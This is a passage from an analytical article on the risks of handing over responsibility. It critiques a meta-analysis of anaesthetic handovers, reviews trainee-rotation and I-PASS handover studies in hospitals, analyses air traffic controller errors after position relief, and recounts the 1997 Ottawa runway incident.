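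They describe the 1.44 as an adjusted ratio, but that cannot be right. One of the eight studies, by Hyder and colleagues, covered 927 bowel operations and had an adjusted ratio of exactly 1.44. All the others were lower:

| Study | Patients | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | 313,066 | 1.23 (1.16 to 1.32) |
| Terekhov and colleagues | 140,754 | 0.96 (0.90 to 1.02) |
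| Saager and colleagues | 138,932 | 1.08 (1.05 to 1.10) |
| Saha and colleagues | 121,077 | 1.09 (1.05 to 1.12) |
| Kannampallil and colleagues | 78,321 | 0.92 (0.75 to 1.13) |
| O’Reilly-Shah and colleagues | 12,111 | 1.05 (0.92 to 1.19) |
| HandiCAP | 1,772 | 0.89 (0.72 to 1.10) |
| Hyder and colleagues | 927 | 1.44 (1.09 to 1.91) |

An average can't equal the highest number when all the others are lower. The most likely explanation is that Zou and colleagues pooled the raw counts, which brings back the differences between operations that the original researchers had tried to remove. At Emory, for instance, the raw risk ratio was 1.47.

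Pooling the eight adjusted ratios by a standard random-effects method gives about 1.07, with an interval from roughly 1.01 to 1.13. This figure is rough because some studies measured the effect of each additional handover and others measured the effect of having any handover at all. But it is much closer to the Cleveland result than to 1.44, and HandiCAP's result does not rule it out.

The results also vary too much between studies for a single average to mean much. Zou and colleagues report a heterogeneity of 97.6% for the combined outcome, which means that nearly all the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The association persisted when they removed each study in turn, so no single study was responsible for it, but this check cannot detect a fault that most of the studies share. If 13 cohorts all contain too many long operations in the handover group,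 pooling them makes the estimate more precise but no less biased. The one trial that avoids this problem contributes only about one patient in 600.

The table of included studies also has mistakes. It labels all 13 cohorts "single-center", although Jones and Sun used data from hospitals across Ontario, and Hannan and colleagues used data on heart surgery across New York State. The discussion names single-centre design and small samples as weaknesses of the evidence. The table also lists no adjustment variables for Sun and colleagues, who adjusted for dozens, and puts HandiCAP's ratio for the combined outcome next to mortality. These errors do not change the pooled figure, but they are a reason to check the original studies before relying on the review.

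### When trainees rotate off a ward

An anaesthetic handover concerns one patient for a few hours. In teaching hospitals, trainee doctors also hand over all their patients at once when they move to a new posting every two to four weeks. Unlike a day nurse, they do not return the next morning.

Denson, Jensen and colleagues examined 230,701 discharges from ten American veterans' hospitals (*Association between end-of-rotation resident transition in care and mortality*, 2016). They compared deaths among patients who were on a ward when trainee doctors rotated against deaths among all other patients. The adjusted death rate in hospital was higher when the interns changed, alone or together with the more senior residents, but not when only the residents changed. Death rates within 30 and 90 days were higher in all three cases.

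In a second analysis in the same paper, Denson and colleagues compared patients admitted in the last two days before a changeover with patients admitted on the same days two weeks later, and found no significant difference. This comparison is fairer because the main analysis put many long-stay patients, who tend to be sicker, into the changeover group. The median stay was only three days, and a patient who stays for three weeks is far more likely to be on the ward on changeover day than one who stays for two days. Denson and colleagues adjusted for length of stay, but the second method avoids much of the problem. However, it uses fewer patients, so it could have missed a modest effect.

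Later research has mostly supported the second result. Manzoor, Sundrelingam and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Resident and Attending Physician End-of-Rotation Changeover Days*, studied 95,282 patients at four Toronto hospitals where residents changed on the first Monday of the month. They compared patients whose first Monday after admission was a changeover day with those whose first Monday was an ordinary one. Since patients don't choose which Monday follows their admission, the two groups were almost identical in age, illness and time already spent in hospital. In the week after a changeover Monday, 2.4% of patients died, compared with 2.5% after an ordinary Monday. Transfers to critical care did not differ either.

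The changeover did lengthen patients' stays, by 0.2 days on average (0.09 to 0.30), and fewer patients went home on the day itself. Manzoor and colleagues suggest that new doctors may hesitate to discharge someone they have only just met. Across the four hospitals, the delay adds up to between 327 and 504 extra bed-days a year. In 2013 the hospitals moved the senior physicians' changeover to a Wednesday or Thursday, so that a whole team would no longer leave at once. The extra stay shrank slightly afterwards, but the change was small enough to be due to chance.

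Yearly and half-yearly changeovers are harder to interpret because many of the newcomers are also less experienced. In England, newly qualified doctors start on the first Wednesday in August. *Assessing the impact of a shadowing programme on in-hospital mortality* cites a study in which patients admitted that day had a higher risk of early death than those admitted on the last Wednesday in July. Inexperience could explain the higher risk just as well as unfamiliarity with the patients. The health service responded in 2012 by having new doctors shadow their predecessors.

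Farid, Tsugawa and Jena avoided that difficulty in *Assessment of Care Handoffs Among Hospitalist Physicians and 30-Day Mortality* (2021) by studying fully trained doctors. American hospitalists, who treat only hospital inpatients, usually work a block of consecutive days and then pass their patients to a colleague. Patients who arrive near the end of a block are more likely to change doctor than those who arrive five days earlier, but the two groups are otherwise similar. Across 597,288 hospital stays, 10.6% of patients in each group died within 30 days.

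Among the sickest quarter of patients, however, 27.8% of those admitted near the end of a block died, compared with 26.8% of those admitted earlier, a difference of about one patient in 100 (0.5 to 1.4). The true effect of changing doctor could be larger, because some patients admitted late went home before the block ended and some admitted earlier changed doctor anyway. Farid and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and it needs confirmation. *Impact of Resident Rotations on Critically Ill Patient Outcomes*, a French study of six-monthly rotations in intensive care, also found no overall rise in deaths, but deaths did rise among the less severely ill.

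## Do structured protocols such as I-PASS reduce errors?

Hospitals can't avoid handing patients over, so most attempts to reduce the harm have focused on improving how staff do it. The most studied method is I-PASS, which the paediatricians Amy Starmer and Christopher Landrigan developed with colleagues for residents (trainee doctors) in American hospitals. According to Harvard Medical School, the two noticed in the late 2000s that residents learned a set format for taking a patient's history and another for presenting a case on ward rounds, but had almost nothing similar for handovers.

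### The five parts of I-PASS

I-PASS is a mnemonic for what the two doctors should cover for each patient, in order. Illness severity comes first. The person handing over calls the patient stable, unstable or a "watcher", someone who could get worse. The night doctor then knows whom to visit first. Starting with severity also guards against the problem that Chang and colleagues found in Chicago, where the point that the person handing over thought most important usually did not get across.

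The patient summary covers why the patient came in, what has happened since, what the day team thinks is wrong and what it plans to do. It is meant to keep the team from leaving out facts or the reasoning that connects them. The action list then sets out each task, when it is due and who will do it, so that two people don't each assume the other will make a phone call.

Situation awareness and contingency planning means explaining what might go wrong overnight and what to do if it does. Doctors often leave this out when they have no format to follow, as the simulations in Geneva showed. Without this information, the night doctor has to work out a plan for a patient she has never met.

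The last part, synthesis by receiver, is the read-back, which catches anything the night doctor misheard or failed to take in. It cannot catch what the day doctor forgot to mention, or a mistake by the day doctor, which the night doctor would simply repeat.

### One patient handed over twice

Suppose that Mr Hall, who is 68, came into hospital yesterday with pneumonia. He also has heart failure, so his heart pumps weakly and extra fluid tends to collect in his lungs. At four in the afternoon his blood pressure fell to 88. The day doctor gave him half a litre of fluid through a drip, which raised it to 104, but he became breathless and needed twice as much oxygen. The day doctor decided against giving any more. At eight in the evening, the handover to the night doctor goes like this:

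> "Bed 12, Mr Hall, 68, pneumonia with a bit of heart failure. He's on antibiotics. His pressure was low this afternoon but it came up with some fluid. There's a blood test to chase. He should be fine."

All the facts in this handover are correct. Lactate, a substance in the blood, often rises when tissues get too little oxygen. In I-PASS form, the handover might go as follows.

| Part | What the doctors say |
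|---|---|
| Illness severity | "Mr Hall in bed 12 is a watcher." |
| Patient summary | "He's 68 and came in yesterday with pneumonia. He also has heart failure. At four his pressure fell to 88. Half a litre of fluid brought it up to 104, but he got breathless and his oxygen went from two litres to four. I think the fluid went to his lungs." |
| Action list | "His repeat lactate is due at ten. Please look it up, and call the senior resident if it's above 2." |
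| Situation awareness and contingency plans | "His pressure may drop again tonight. If it goes below 90, don't give more fluid. Go and see him, and call intensive care about drugs to raise it." |
| Synthesis by receiver (the night doctor) | "So he's a watcher, and fluid made his breathing worse. I'll check the lactate at ten. If his pressure goes below 90, I see him and call intensive care, and I don't give fluid." |

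At 3 a.m., a nurse phones the night doctor to report that Mr Hall's blood pressure is 86. If the doctor received the first handover, she knows only that fluid worked in the afternoon, so she may well order more over the phone, which could fill his lungs. The record would show that he needed more oxygen after the fluid, but "he should be fine" gave her little reason to check it. If she received the second handover, she goes to his bedside and calls intensive care.

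The structured version is 141 words long instead of 38 and takes roughly a minute to say instead of 15 seconds. Its contingency plan covers only what the day doctor foresaw, but a night doctor who knows that Mr Hall is a watcher may get to his bed sooner if something else goes wrong.

Many hospitals use a shorter format called SBAR. *When teamwork is not enough* (Kim, 2026) describes its four parts as the patient's situation, the background, the clinical assessment and the recommended action. SBAR is quick and ends with a request, which suits a nurse's call at three in the morning: "Mr Hall's pressure is 86. He has pneumonia and heart failure. I think he's getting worse. Please come and see him." It is less complete for handing over a whole night's cover, because it has no part for what might go wrong later or for a read-back.

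### The 2014 study in nine hospitals

Starmer, Spector and colleagues tested I-PASS at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014). They counted errors at each hospital for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, and then counted again for six months at the same time of year as the first count. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, the errors that harmed a patient, fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100.

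Besides learning the mnemonic, residents attended a two-hour workshop on teamwork and handovers, spent an hour on role play and worked through a computer module. Senior doctors learned to teach the method, watched residents hand over and gave them feedback. Each hospital also ran a publicity campaign with posters and a logo, and introduced a written I-PASS form, which seven of the nine built into their electronic records. Starmer and colleagues tested these measures together, so they could not tell which one reduced errors. The read-back or the new form may have helped, or residents may have taken more care because senior doctors were watching.

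Handovers took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4, so the extra content presumably replaced other talk. Observers followed residents for 8,128 hours and found no significant change in the time they spent with patients or at the computer.

To find errors, a research nurse at each hospital read all the records and orders on the ward five days a week. The nurse also collected incident reports, asked the ward nurses about problems and used a survey that residents filled in after each shift. Two physicians then judged each suspected error without knowing whether it had happened before or after the programme. They agreed on 70% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.47, so deciding what counted as an error took a good deal of judgement.

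The research nurses knew whether they were working before or after the programme. If they searched a little less thoroughly afterwards, they would have sent the physicians fewer incidents to judge, and blinding the physicians to the period would not have corrected this. This is less likely to explain the fall in errors because harm from treatment that involved no error, which better handovers should not affect, stayed almost level, at 3.0 events per 100 admissions before the programme and 2.8 after. Less thorough nurses would probably have found less of this harm too.

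The types of error that fell are harder to explain. Better communication could plausibly have reduced diagnostic errors, which fell from 3.3 to 2.1 per 100 admissions. Medication errors, about half of the total, hardly changed. But errors in taking a history or examining a patient fell from 43 to none, although the programme did not teach residents to examine patients. "Other and multifactorial" errors fell by more than half and accounted for about 40% of the total reduction. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect a change in what the nurses recorded.

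Results also differed widely between hospitals:

| Hospital | Errors per 100 admissions before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0 | 29.8 |
| 2 | 25.9 | 15.7 |
| 3 | 56.3 | 39.8 |
| 4 | 16.2 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 22.1 | 26.0 |
| 6 | 14.4 | 10.3 |
| 7 | 19.0 | 20.2 |
| 8 | 20.8 | 16.6 |
| 9 | 10.8 | 7.9 |

Starmer and colleagues found statistically significant reductions in errors at six of the nine hospitals. The changes at the other three, hospitals 5, 7 and 8, could be due to chance. Handovers improved at all nine, so better handovers did not reliably lead to fewer errors.

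Hospitals 1 and 3 started with far more errors than the others and contributed about two thirds of the overall reduction. Without them, the error rate falls from 17.3 to 15.1 per 100 admissions, a drop of 13% instead of 23%. Ignoring them would be unfair, since hospitals with many errors may have the most to gain, but a hospital that starts with an ordinary error rate should probably expect a reduction of less than 23%.

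The study's most serious weakness is that it had no comparison group of hospitals that went without the programme over the same months. Other changes in the hospitals could therefore have contributed to the reduction. American residents' working hours, for instance, came under new rules in 2011, when the study began. The nine hospitals started the programme in three waves, which makes it less likely that a single outside event caused the whole reduction, but a general trend towards safer care would still look like an effect of I-PASS. Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not prove cause and effect, though they think the programme is the most likely explanation.

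### The 2022 study in 32 hospitals

The developers then tried I-PASS in a wider range of hospitals and wards, including 12 community hospitals and many adult wards. ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022) reports that major adverse events that residents linked to handovers fell by 47%, from 1.7 to 0.9 per resident per year. Minor ones fell by the same proportion, from 17.5 to 9.3.

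The 47% reduction reported in 2022 is not directly comparable with the 30% reduction in the 2014 study, because the researchers counted events differently. In 2014, nurses searched the records for errors, including ones nobody on the ward had noticed. The 2022 figures come from a survey that residents filled in at the end of a rotation. Residents could not report errors they had never noticed, and they may have forgotten one from three weeks earlier. They also knew whether they had received the training, and they did not return about 41% of the surveys.

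The bias could go in either direction. Training may have made residents quicker to recognise a bad handover, which would increase reports. But residents who had spent months learning a method from enthusiastic supervisors may have been reluctant to report that it had failed. The survey shows that residents believed handovers were causing less harm, but it is weak evidence of how much the harm fell.

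The evidence that the handovers themselves changed is much clearer. Observers heard all five parts in 66% of spoken handovers, up from 20%, and good read-backs rose from 31% to 83%. The observers also knew whether the training had taken place, but changes this large are unlikely to come from generous scoring alone. Although the hospitals had less money and administrative help than those in the 2014 study, Harvard Medical School reports that they were still using I-PASS a year after their own study ended.

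Starmer and Landrigan have a financial interest in I-PASS. In 2016, after the nine-hospital study but well before the developers published the larger one, they co-founded the I-PASS Patient Safety Institute, a company that provides training and software to about 50 hospitals. Both own shares in it and are paid for their work. Boston Children's Hospital, where they are based, also owns shares. This is a good reason to look for trials by other people, especially since the most favourable results come from the developers, but it does not show that anyone distorted the results.

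### Randomised trials

Parent, LaGrone and Albirair (2018), in *Effect of standardized handoff curriculum on improved clinician preparedness*, tested a version of I-PASS in eight intensive care units at two hospital systems. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which all units start with their usual handovers and switch to the new method in random order. This lets researchers compare units that have switched with units still waiting in the same month, which a before-and-after study does not allow.

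Clinicians felt badly prepared for their shift after 7.2% of the structured handovers and 10.2% of the usual ones, an odds ratio of about 0.68. The trial's adjusted odds ratio was 0.19 (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.74), so the estimated benefit depends heavily on the statistical model. Patients did not leave intensive care sooner or spend less time on a ventilator, and they were no less likely to need a breathing tube put back in.

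UW Medicine's *Protocol improves ICU patient hand-offs at shift changes* adds a more objective result. Under the protocol, staff placed fewer orders in the two hours before the morning round, when incoming residents often try to correct the night's oversights. But fewer than a third of the eligible clinicians took part, and those who did knew which kind of handover they were using. The trial also measured communication errors by asking clinicians about them, so its error results are hard to compare with those of the 2014 study, in which nurses searched for errors.

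A later trial in Argentina did search patients' records for harm. In *Implementing a program to improve handoffs and reduce adverse events*, Jorro-Barón, Suarez-Anzorena and colleagues (2020) report introducing a Spanish version of the whole bundle in six children's intensive care units, again in random order. Reviewers checked 1,465 records for 37 clues to possible harm, such as a dose of naloxone, a drug that reverses an opioid overdose. Whenever they found one, they read further to see whether treatment had injured the child.

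Receivers gave a read-back in 1.3% of handovers before the programme and 87.6% afterwards. Handing over each patient took about 80 seconds longer, although the handover meetings as a whole did not get longer. But the rate of preventable adverse events stayed at 60.4 per 1,000 days in hospital. The rate ratio was 1.0, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.34, which just excludes the 30% reduction found in the 2014 study. The share of staff who said that important information often got lost at shift changes was about 42% before the programme and 45% afterwards.

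The same programme might still help on an ordinary ward. Intensive care staff watch their patients closely and may notice a gap in a handover before it does harm. Some of the units had used I-PASS for only four months by the end of the trial. The largest category of harm was hospital infections. Handovers can do little to prevent these, and they did not fall in the 2014 study either. The reviewers worked in the units and would have known when the programme began, but this would more likely have made I-PASS look better than worse.

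*Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward* (Tam, Nijjar and colleagues, 2018) compared nine ward teams in Vancouver, chosen at random for handover training, with nine others that handed over as usual during the same three months. The training used the mnemonic SIGNOUT? instead of I-PASS, and included a rule for choosing which patients to mention, because one doctor covered all 100 to 110 patients at night. Trained teams handed over about a third more patients. A reviewer who did not know which team each patient belonged to helped search the records, which showed errors for 12 of 250 patients from trained teams (4.8%) and 8 of 196 from the others (4.1%).

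Only twenty patients had errors, too few to show whether the training reduced them. The interval for the relative risk ran from 0.49 to 2.82, so the training could have halved the risk or nearly tripled it. Both groups also handed over to the same night doctors, who may have carried habits from one group to the other. Apart from the number of handovers, the clearest difference was that trained teams' patients had more tests and treatments overnight. The night doctors may have followed up more of what needed doing, or they may just have done extra work.

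Supporters of I-PASS have two replies to these disappointing trials. The first is that hospitals now know about structured handovers, so the comparison groups are better than they were in 2011. This may be true in North America, but it does not explain the Argentine result, because read-backs were almost unknown there before the programme. The second is that randomised trials are a poor way to learn about changes that depend on leadership, local history and the details of how people carry them out. Donald Berwick, a prominent advocate of improving hospital care, made this argument in 2008 about emergency response teams. But if those factors affect the result, they could also have caused the improvement in a before-and-after study.

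The results suggest that structured handovers have a real but modest benefit. They probably prevent some errors on wards where handovers are poor and few other people would catch the mistake. The 30% reduction in harm is more likely near the top of the range a hospital can expect than in the middle.

### I-PASS in ordinary use

Hospitals that adopt I-PASS on their own often leave out most of the programme. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital in Atlanta that could not manage the whole programme. It kept the mnemonic, put a written form in the electronic record and replaced conversation with a chat message. In a survey, 79% of respondents were satisfied with handovers, but clinicians used the form only 45% of the time and stopped using it when the project ended.

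Interviews with 13 of the clinicians explain why. They had to fill in the form for every patient, including the stable ones, and much of the information was already in their notes. They also had to tell the night staff separately about very sick patients. Night cover could change every three or four hours, and the day doctors suspected that nobody opened the form. One gave up after a few months of "a ton of work with very little to no improvement in handoff". Several wanted to write only about watchers and patients who needed something done overnight, much as the Vancouver teams did.

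The Atlanta pilot suggests that the mnemonic's effect may depend on the training and supervision around it. Kim's findings from staff surveys in 394 hospital units fit this idea. In units where staff rated teamwork higher, they also rated handovers higher, and the link was somewhat stronger where staff regularly reviewed problems and tested changes. However, all three ratings came from the same questionnaire, so staff in a unit with high morale might have rated everything highly.

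Staff who follow a protocol may still adopt some parts and drop others. Osman, Hamed and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the Department of Medicine*, observed 197 handovers at a hospital in Dongola, Sudan, in three rounds. After the first workshops, the share of handovers with a summary statement rose from 11% to 93%. But the share in which the receiver summarised what they had heard fell from 38% to under 3%, and reached 88% only after more training and feedback. Osman and colleagues suggest that junior doctors may hesitate to question a senior doctor's instructions or repeat them back. Judged by an average score, the second round would have looked like a success, even though receivers had almost stopped checking their understanding.

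Some audits rely on even weaker measures. In *Impact of I-PASS handover training on compliance and communication quality*, Omer, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) asked 13 doctors at another Sudanese hospital about handovers from the emergency department to the medical ward. About a week after the training, the doctors reported that almost every item was present in 100% of handovers. They also reported that every grade of doctor from both departments took part every time, which is hard to believe of a busy emergency department. Their answers may reflect what they had just been taught to do.

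*Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* (Osman Ahmed, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105 handovers that observers attended in Khartoum. Doctors stated the severity of the illness in 86% of handovers after I-PASS training, up from 40% before. The observers recorded whether the doctor mentioned severity but did not check whether the assessment was correct, so a doctor who called an unstable patient stable would still have been counted. Osman Ahmed and colleagues say their audit allows no conclusion about patient safety. To find out, a hospital has to pay someone to read the records and count errors and injuries.

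## Do air traffic controllers make more errors just after taking over?

Errors are easier to count in air traffic control than in hospitals. *A Human Factors Review of the Operational Error Literature* (Schroeder, Bailey and colleagues, 2006) reports that American en route centres, which control aircraft between airports, introduced software in the mid-1980s that alerts a manager whenever two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. With this software, soon known as the "snitch patch", nobody has to search through records or rely on staff to report their own errors.

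The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to call a loss of required separation between aircraft an operational error if air traffic control had caused it. En route aircraft must usually stay five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Bailey (2012), in *Analysis of En Route Operational Errors*, sorted 1,293 errors by how much of the required separation was left. About a quarter of the aircraft pairs kept at least 90% of it, which the FAA does not regard as a threat to safety. Only 15 pairs were in the most serious category, with less than 34% left, so most operational errors are controller lapses that did not bring aircraft close to colliding.

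### The position relief briefing

Controllers hand over in four steps, set out in the FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014). In the first, the preview, the incoming controller follows a checklist and reads a display of equipment faults and current operating conditions. They also watch the traffic, listen to the radio and match the aircraft with their flight data. The FAA wants incoming controllers to learn as much as they can this way, because talking adds to the workload of the controller still handling aircraft.

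Next, the outgoing controller gives a verbal briefing, explaining anything abnormal that the display does not show, describing the traffic, and going over which aircraft are in radio contact. The FAA revised the procedure in 2011 after several losses of communication with aircraft, according to its *Document Change Proposal/Briefing Sheet* (2011). The newcomer asks questions until satisfied, but the 2014 steps do not include a read-back.

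In the third step, the newcomer says or signals that they have taken responsibility, and the outgoing controller notes the time. In the last step, the review, the newcomer checks the information again while the outgoing controller stays to look over the checklist and notes, correct any omissions and see whether the newcomer needs help. In practice, this overlap generally lasts less than 30 seconds, according to *En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough, 2008).

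The FAA holds both controllers equally responsible for a complete and accurate briefing and tells them not to rush. Since July 2026, it has also required them to keep the checklist displayed throughout the briefing, according to the FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2026).

Some handover checklists cover the outgoing controller's plans more fully than others. PRAWNS, described earlier, mostly covers background such as weather and runways. *Handover/Takeover of Operational ATC Working Positions/Responses* gives an alternative called SUSIS (sector, unusual, situation, information, split). The "sector" item includes current conflicts between aircraft and how the outgoing controller intends to solve them.

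Knowing the plan matters because it helps a newcomer build up a picture of the traffic. Researchers at EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation, modelled this process, and Bailey and colleagues adapted the model. The newcomer first recalls what the sector normally looks like, then watches the radar and guesses what the outgoing controller is doing. During the briefing, the newcomer tests those guesses and works out the plan behind the instructions. They then imagine the next few minutes under that plan, looking for conflicts that nobody has mentioned, and finally adopt the plan or change it.

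An incoming controller who knows the sector well can rely mostly on a general feel for the traffic. This usually works, but they may not realise that the outgoing controller was going to turn one aircraft within the next ten minutes. Investigators can tell from the recorded briefing whether it was complete, but not whether the incoming controller understood it.

### Why investigators suspected the briefing

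Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 45 years of research on operational errors and found that studies repeatedly showed a relatively high share of errors in the first 20 minutes after a controller took over, in both towers and en route centres. Lowry and colleagues (2005), cited by Bailey and colleagues, found that each of the first three ten-minute intervals contained 15% to 18% of all errors.

The handover briefing was an obvious possible cause, and the FAA repeatedly tried to improve it, but errors still peaked soon after controllers took over. However, according to Schroeder and colleagues, investigators attributed only a small percentage of errors to the briefing in their reports.

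The error reports are a poor guide. Bailey and colleagues examined 1,965 en route errors from June 2001 to June 2004, and in 455 of them (23%) the investigator had ticked the box for a briefing problem. The researchers could find details of what had gone wrong with the briefing in only 37 cases, or about 2% of all the errors. Experienced controllers who helped with the study attributed this to investigators sometimes recording any broken rule, such as an unused checklist, even if the error had a different cause.

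The timing also suggests that many of the 455 ticks were unreliable. The errors with ticks were spread over the controllers' time on position in much the same way as errors in general, with 21% in the first ten minutes, whereas errors caused by bad briefings should have clustered soon after the handover. Of the 37 better-documented errors, just over half happened in the first ten minutes and about a fifth in the next ten. None of the 37 was in the most serious category.

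The 2% figure could be too low, because controllers who expect punishment have little reason to explain what they misunderstood. Poor briefings probably cause between 2% and 23% of errors, a range too wide to be very useful.

The 37 cases give some idea of how briefings fail. Investigators and experts identified 39 briefing faults. The outgoing controller gave an incomplete briefing in 15 cases, and the incoming controller failed to use information from the briefing in 14. In six, the controllers did not use the checklist. Among errors in the first ten minutes, failing to use information was more common than an incomplete briefing (nine cases to five), though these numbers are very small.

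Some handovers also take place under pressure. Of the 74 error reports whose narratives mentioned the briefing, 61 involved one controller replacing another. The other 13 involved a controller who came to help by taking over some of the tasks at a position or half of a sector. Supervisors split the work like this when traffic is becoming too much for one person, so the controller who needs to give a careful briefing has little time for it. Bailey and colleagues found that the problem was often a late decision to ask for or send help.

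When traffic is light, positions are combined so that one controller takes on a second. The FAA's 2014 procedure calls for extra care at these times because more than one handover may be happening at once. LaGuardia airport in New York has a rule against combining tower positions within 90 minutes of the start of a shift. The rule alone is not evidence that a handover caused the collision at the airport in March 2026.

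### Errors per controller still at work

A simpler explanation for the early peak is an exposure effect. All spells at a position include the first ten minutes, but few last more than 90 minutes, so more controllers are at work in the first ten-minute interval than in any later one. More errors will therefore happen in that interval even if the risk never changes.

To test whether controllers make more errors just after taking over, researchers needed records of how long controllers stayed on position when nothing went wrong. For years, agreements between the FAA and its workforce prevented the release of those records, even for research. Bailey eventually obtained them for 2006 and used data from six en route centres: Chicago, Washington, Indianapolis, New York, Cleveland and Atlanta. The data covered 290 errors and 1,397,206 spells on position.

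The rates below are the number of errors in each interval divided by the number of controllers still on position. The last column shows how the 290 errors would have been distributed if the risk had been the same in every ten-minute interval.

| Minutes since taking over | Errors | Controllers still on position | Errors per 100,000 controllers | Errors expected at constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
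| 0–10 | 52 | 1,397,206 | 3.7 | 51 |
| 11–20 | 43 | 1,263,945 | 3.4 | 46 |
| 21–30 | 50 | 1,158,270 | 4.3 | 42 |
| 31–40 | 36 | 1,035,214 | 3.5 | 38 |
| 41–50 | 25 | 874,583 | 2.9 | 32 |
| 51–60 | 24 | 681,312 | 3.5 | 25 |
| 61–70 | 26 | 510,628 | 5.1 | 19 |
| 71–80 | 15 | 372,515 | 4.0 | 14 |
| 81–90 | 6 | 257,452 | 2.3 | 9 |

Exactly half of the errors happened in the first 30 minutes, but the early peak in these data is almost entirely due to more controllers being at work then. If the risk per working controller had stayed constant, 51 errors would have been expected in the first ten minutes, and 52 occurred.

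The error rates vary between intervals no more than chance would usually produce (a chi-squared test across all the intervals gives a p-value of about 0.7). The highest rate in the table comes just after an hour, which Bailey tentatively links to fatigue. Only 13 errors happened after 90 minutes, too few to give reliable rates.

The calculation counts everyone who was on position at the start of an interval as staying until the end, but 133,261 controllers left within the first ten minutes. Counting controllers who left during an interval as present for half of it raises the first three rates to 3.9, 3.6 and 4.6, so the pattern is the same.

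### How many errors might come from the handover?

The report gives rounded error rates of 0.004% for the first ten minutes and 0.003% for the second ten. Bailey suggests that faulty handovers might explain the difference, which is one error per 100,000 position changes. Over 1.4 million spells, that comes to 14 errors, or 27% of the 52.

Most of that estimate comes from rounding. The unrounded rates are 3.72 and 3.40 per 100,000, a difference of 0.32. That would mean four or five errors instead of 14, or about 9% of the 52. Even this assumes the difference is real, although it is small enough to be chance. The rate then rises between the second and third intervals by almost three times as much as it fell. Bailey acknowledges having no explanation for that rise, and a theory that explains the small fall but not the larger rise is not very convincing.

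Bailey also gives the wrong figure for the chance of an error each time a controller signs on. The figure given, four in 100,000, is the average risk for ten minutes of work. There were 290 errors in 1,397,206 spells, so the chance per spell was about 21 in 100,000, or one in 4,800.

Errors are so rare that the rate is quite uncertain even with a million spells. Given 52 errors, the true rate in the first ten minutes could plausibly be anywhere from 2.8 to 4.9 per 100,000. The risk just after a handover could therefore be about a third higher than average, but it is unlikely to be double.

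The exposure effect also undermines a remedy that Bailey and colleagues proposed in 2008, before they had these records. They suggested that if the number of handovers caused the early peak, centres could reduce errors by not relieving controllers who had been on position for ten minutes or less. Almost one spell in ten in 2006 was that short, so this would have avoided many handovers. But someone still has to control the aircraft during those minutes. If a controller who has just taken over is no more likely to make an error than one who has been on position for half an hour, avoiding the handover will not reduce errors, though it would save a briefing.

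### What a flat error rate could hide

The biggest gap in the data is traffic levels, which Bailey did not have. Controllers generally try to hand over when traffic is quiet, so the newcomer's first ten minutes may be easier than the next twenty. If so, an equal error rate in the two periods could mean that the newcomer performs worse at first. But some handovers happen because traffic is building up, which could make the first ten minutes harder. The error rates therefore cannot show whether controllers perform worse just after taking over.

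A bad handover can also cause an error much later. Among the better-documented briefing errors in the 2008 study, one happened 65 minutes after the controller took over and another after 88 minutes. In Bailey's 2012 analysis, errors like these raise the rate in the later intervals, which makes the first ten minutes look safer. The analysis compares controllers who had just taken over with those who had taken over a little earlier, and includes nobody who worked without a handover.

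The six centres had the most errors in 2006 and were among the busiest, so they may not represent quieter ones. Bailey did not analyse how serious the errors were, although the 2008 study had found no meaningful link between severity and time on position. The figures are 20 years old, and controllers' equipment has changed since.

The results also may not apply to airport towers. Controllers there work partly by looking out of the window, aircraft pass within seconds of each other on the runway, and in 2006 the FAA still depended on people to report tower errors. Investigations of single incidents can show what goes wrong in a tower handover, but they cannot provide an error rate.

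### Ottawa, 1997

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A97H0002* describes a handover at Ottawa airport on a snowy morning in early 1997. At 7:51 the airport controller told the crew of an Air Canada jet, bound for Washington with 15 people on board, to move onto runway 25 and wait there. At 7:51:46 he began handing over to the tower supervisor. The handover took 19 seconds, and he did not mention the jet.

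The controller assumed the supervisor already knew there was an aircraft on the runway. The supervisor had been standing behind him when he gave the instruction, but had not plugged in his headset and was thinking about a request from a light aircraft. Both men had also been preoccupied with the lighting on another runway. The supervisor then unplugged the controller's headset and plugged in his own. Both men understood that the supervisor was now responsible for the runway, but the supervisor did not know about the aircraft on it.

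The outgoing controller left the tower immediately, without staying to check on the supervisor. This was probably because he had been a controller for ten months, while the supervisor had 16 years' experience and was in charge of training.

At 7:55:38 the supervisor cleared a cargo plane to land on runway 25. He couldn't see the jet, because the end of the runway was about a mile and a half away and visibility was three quarters of a mile. There were still several ways he could have discovered it:

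- **The flight strip.** Controllers keep a strip of flight data for each aircraft. The outgoing controller had pushed the jet's strip out of line, or "cocked" it, to remind himself that it was on the runway without clearance to take off. The supervisor never used this method and did not notice.
- **The ground radar.** The only screen was near another controller's desk. The supervisor glanced at it from where he was and mistook a different aircraft, waiting on the taxiway, for the Air Canada jet. A second screen was in storage, although inspectors had recommended installing it in 1992.
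- **The radio.** Ten seconds after clearing the cargo plane, the supervisor asked the Air Canada crew whether they were ready. They answered that they were "in position, ready to go, 25". He was so sure that they were on the taxiway that he missed the discrepancy.

The Air Canada crew might have raised the alarm, but the supervisor had spoken to the cargo plane in French, which they did not understand. When he told them to wait for a landing aircraft, they assumed it was using the other runway. The cargo crew came out of the low visibility about a mile from the runway. At around 200 feet they saw a white jet against the snow and broke off their landing.

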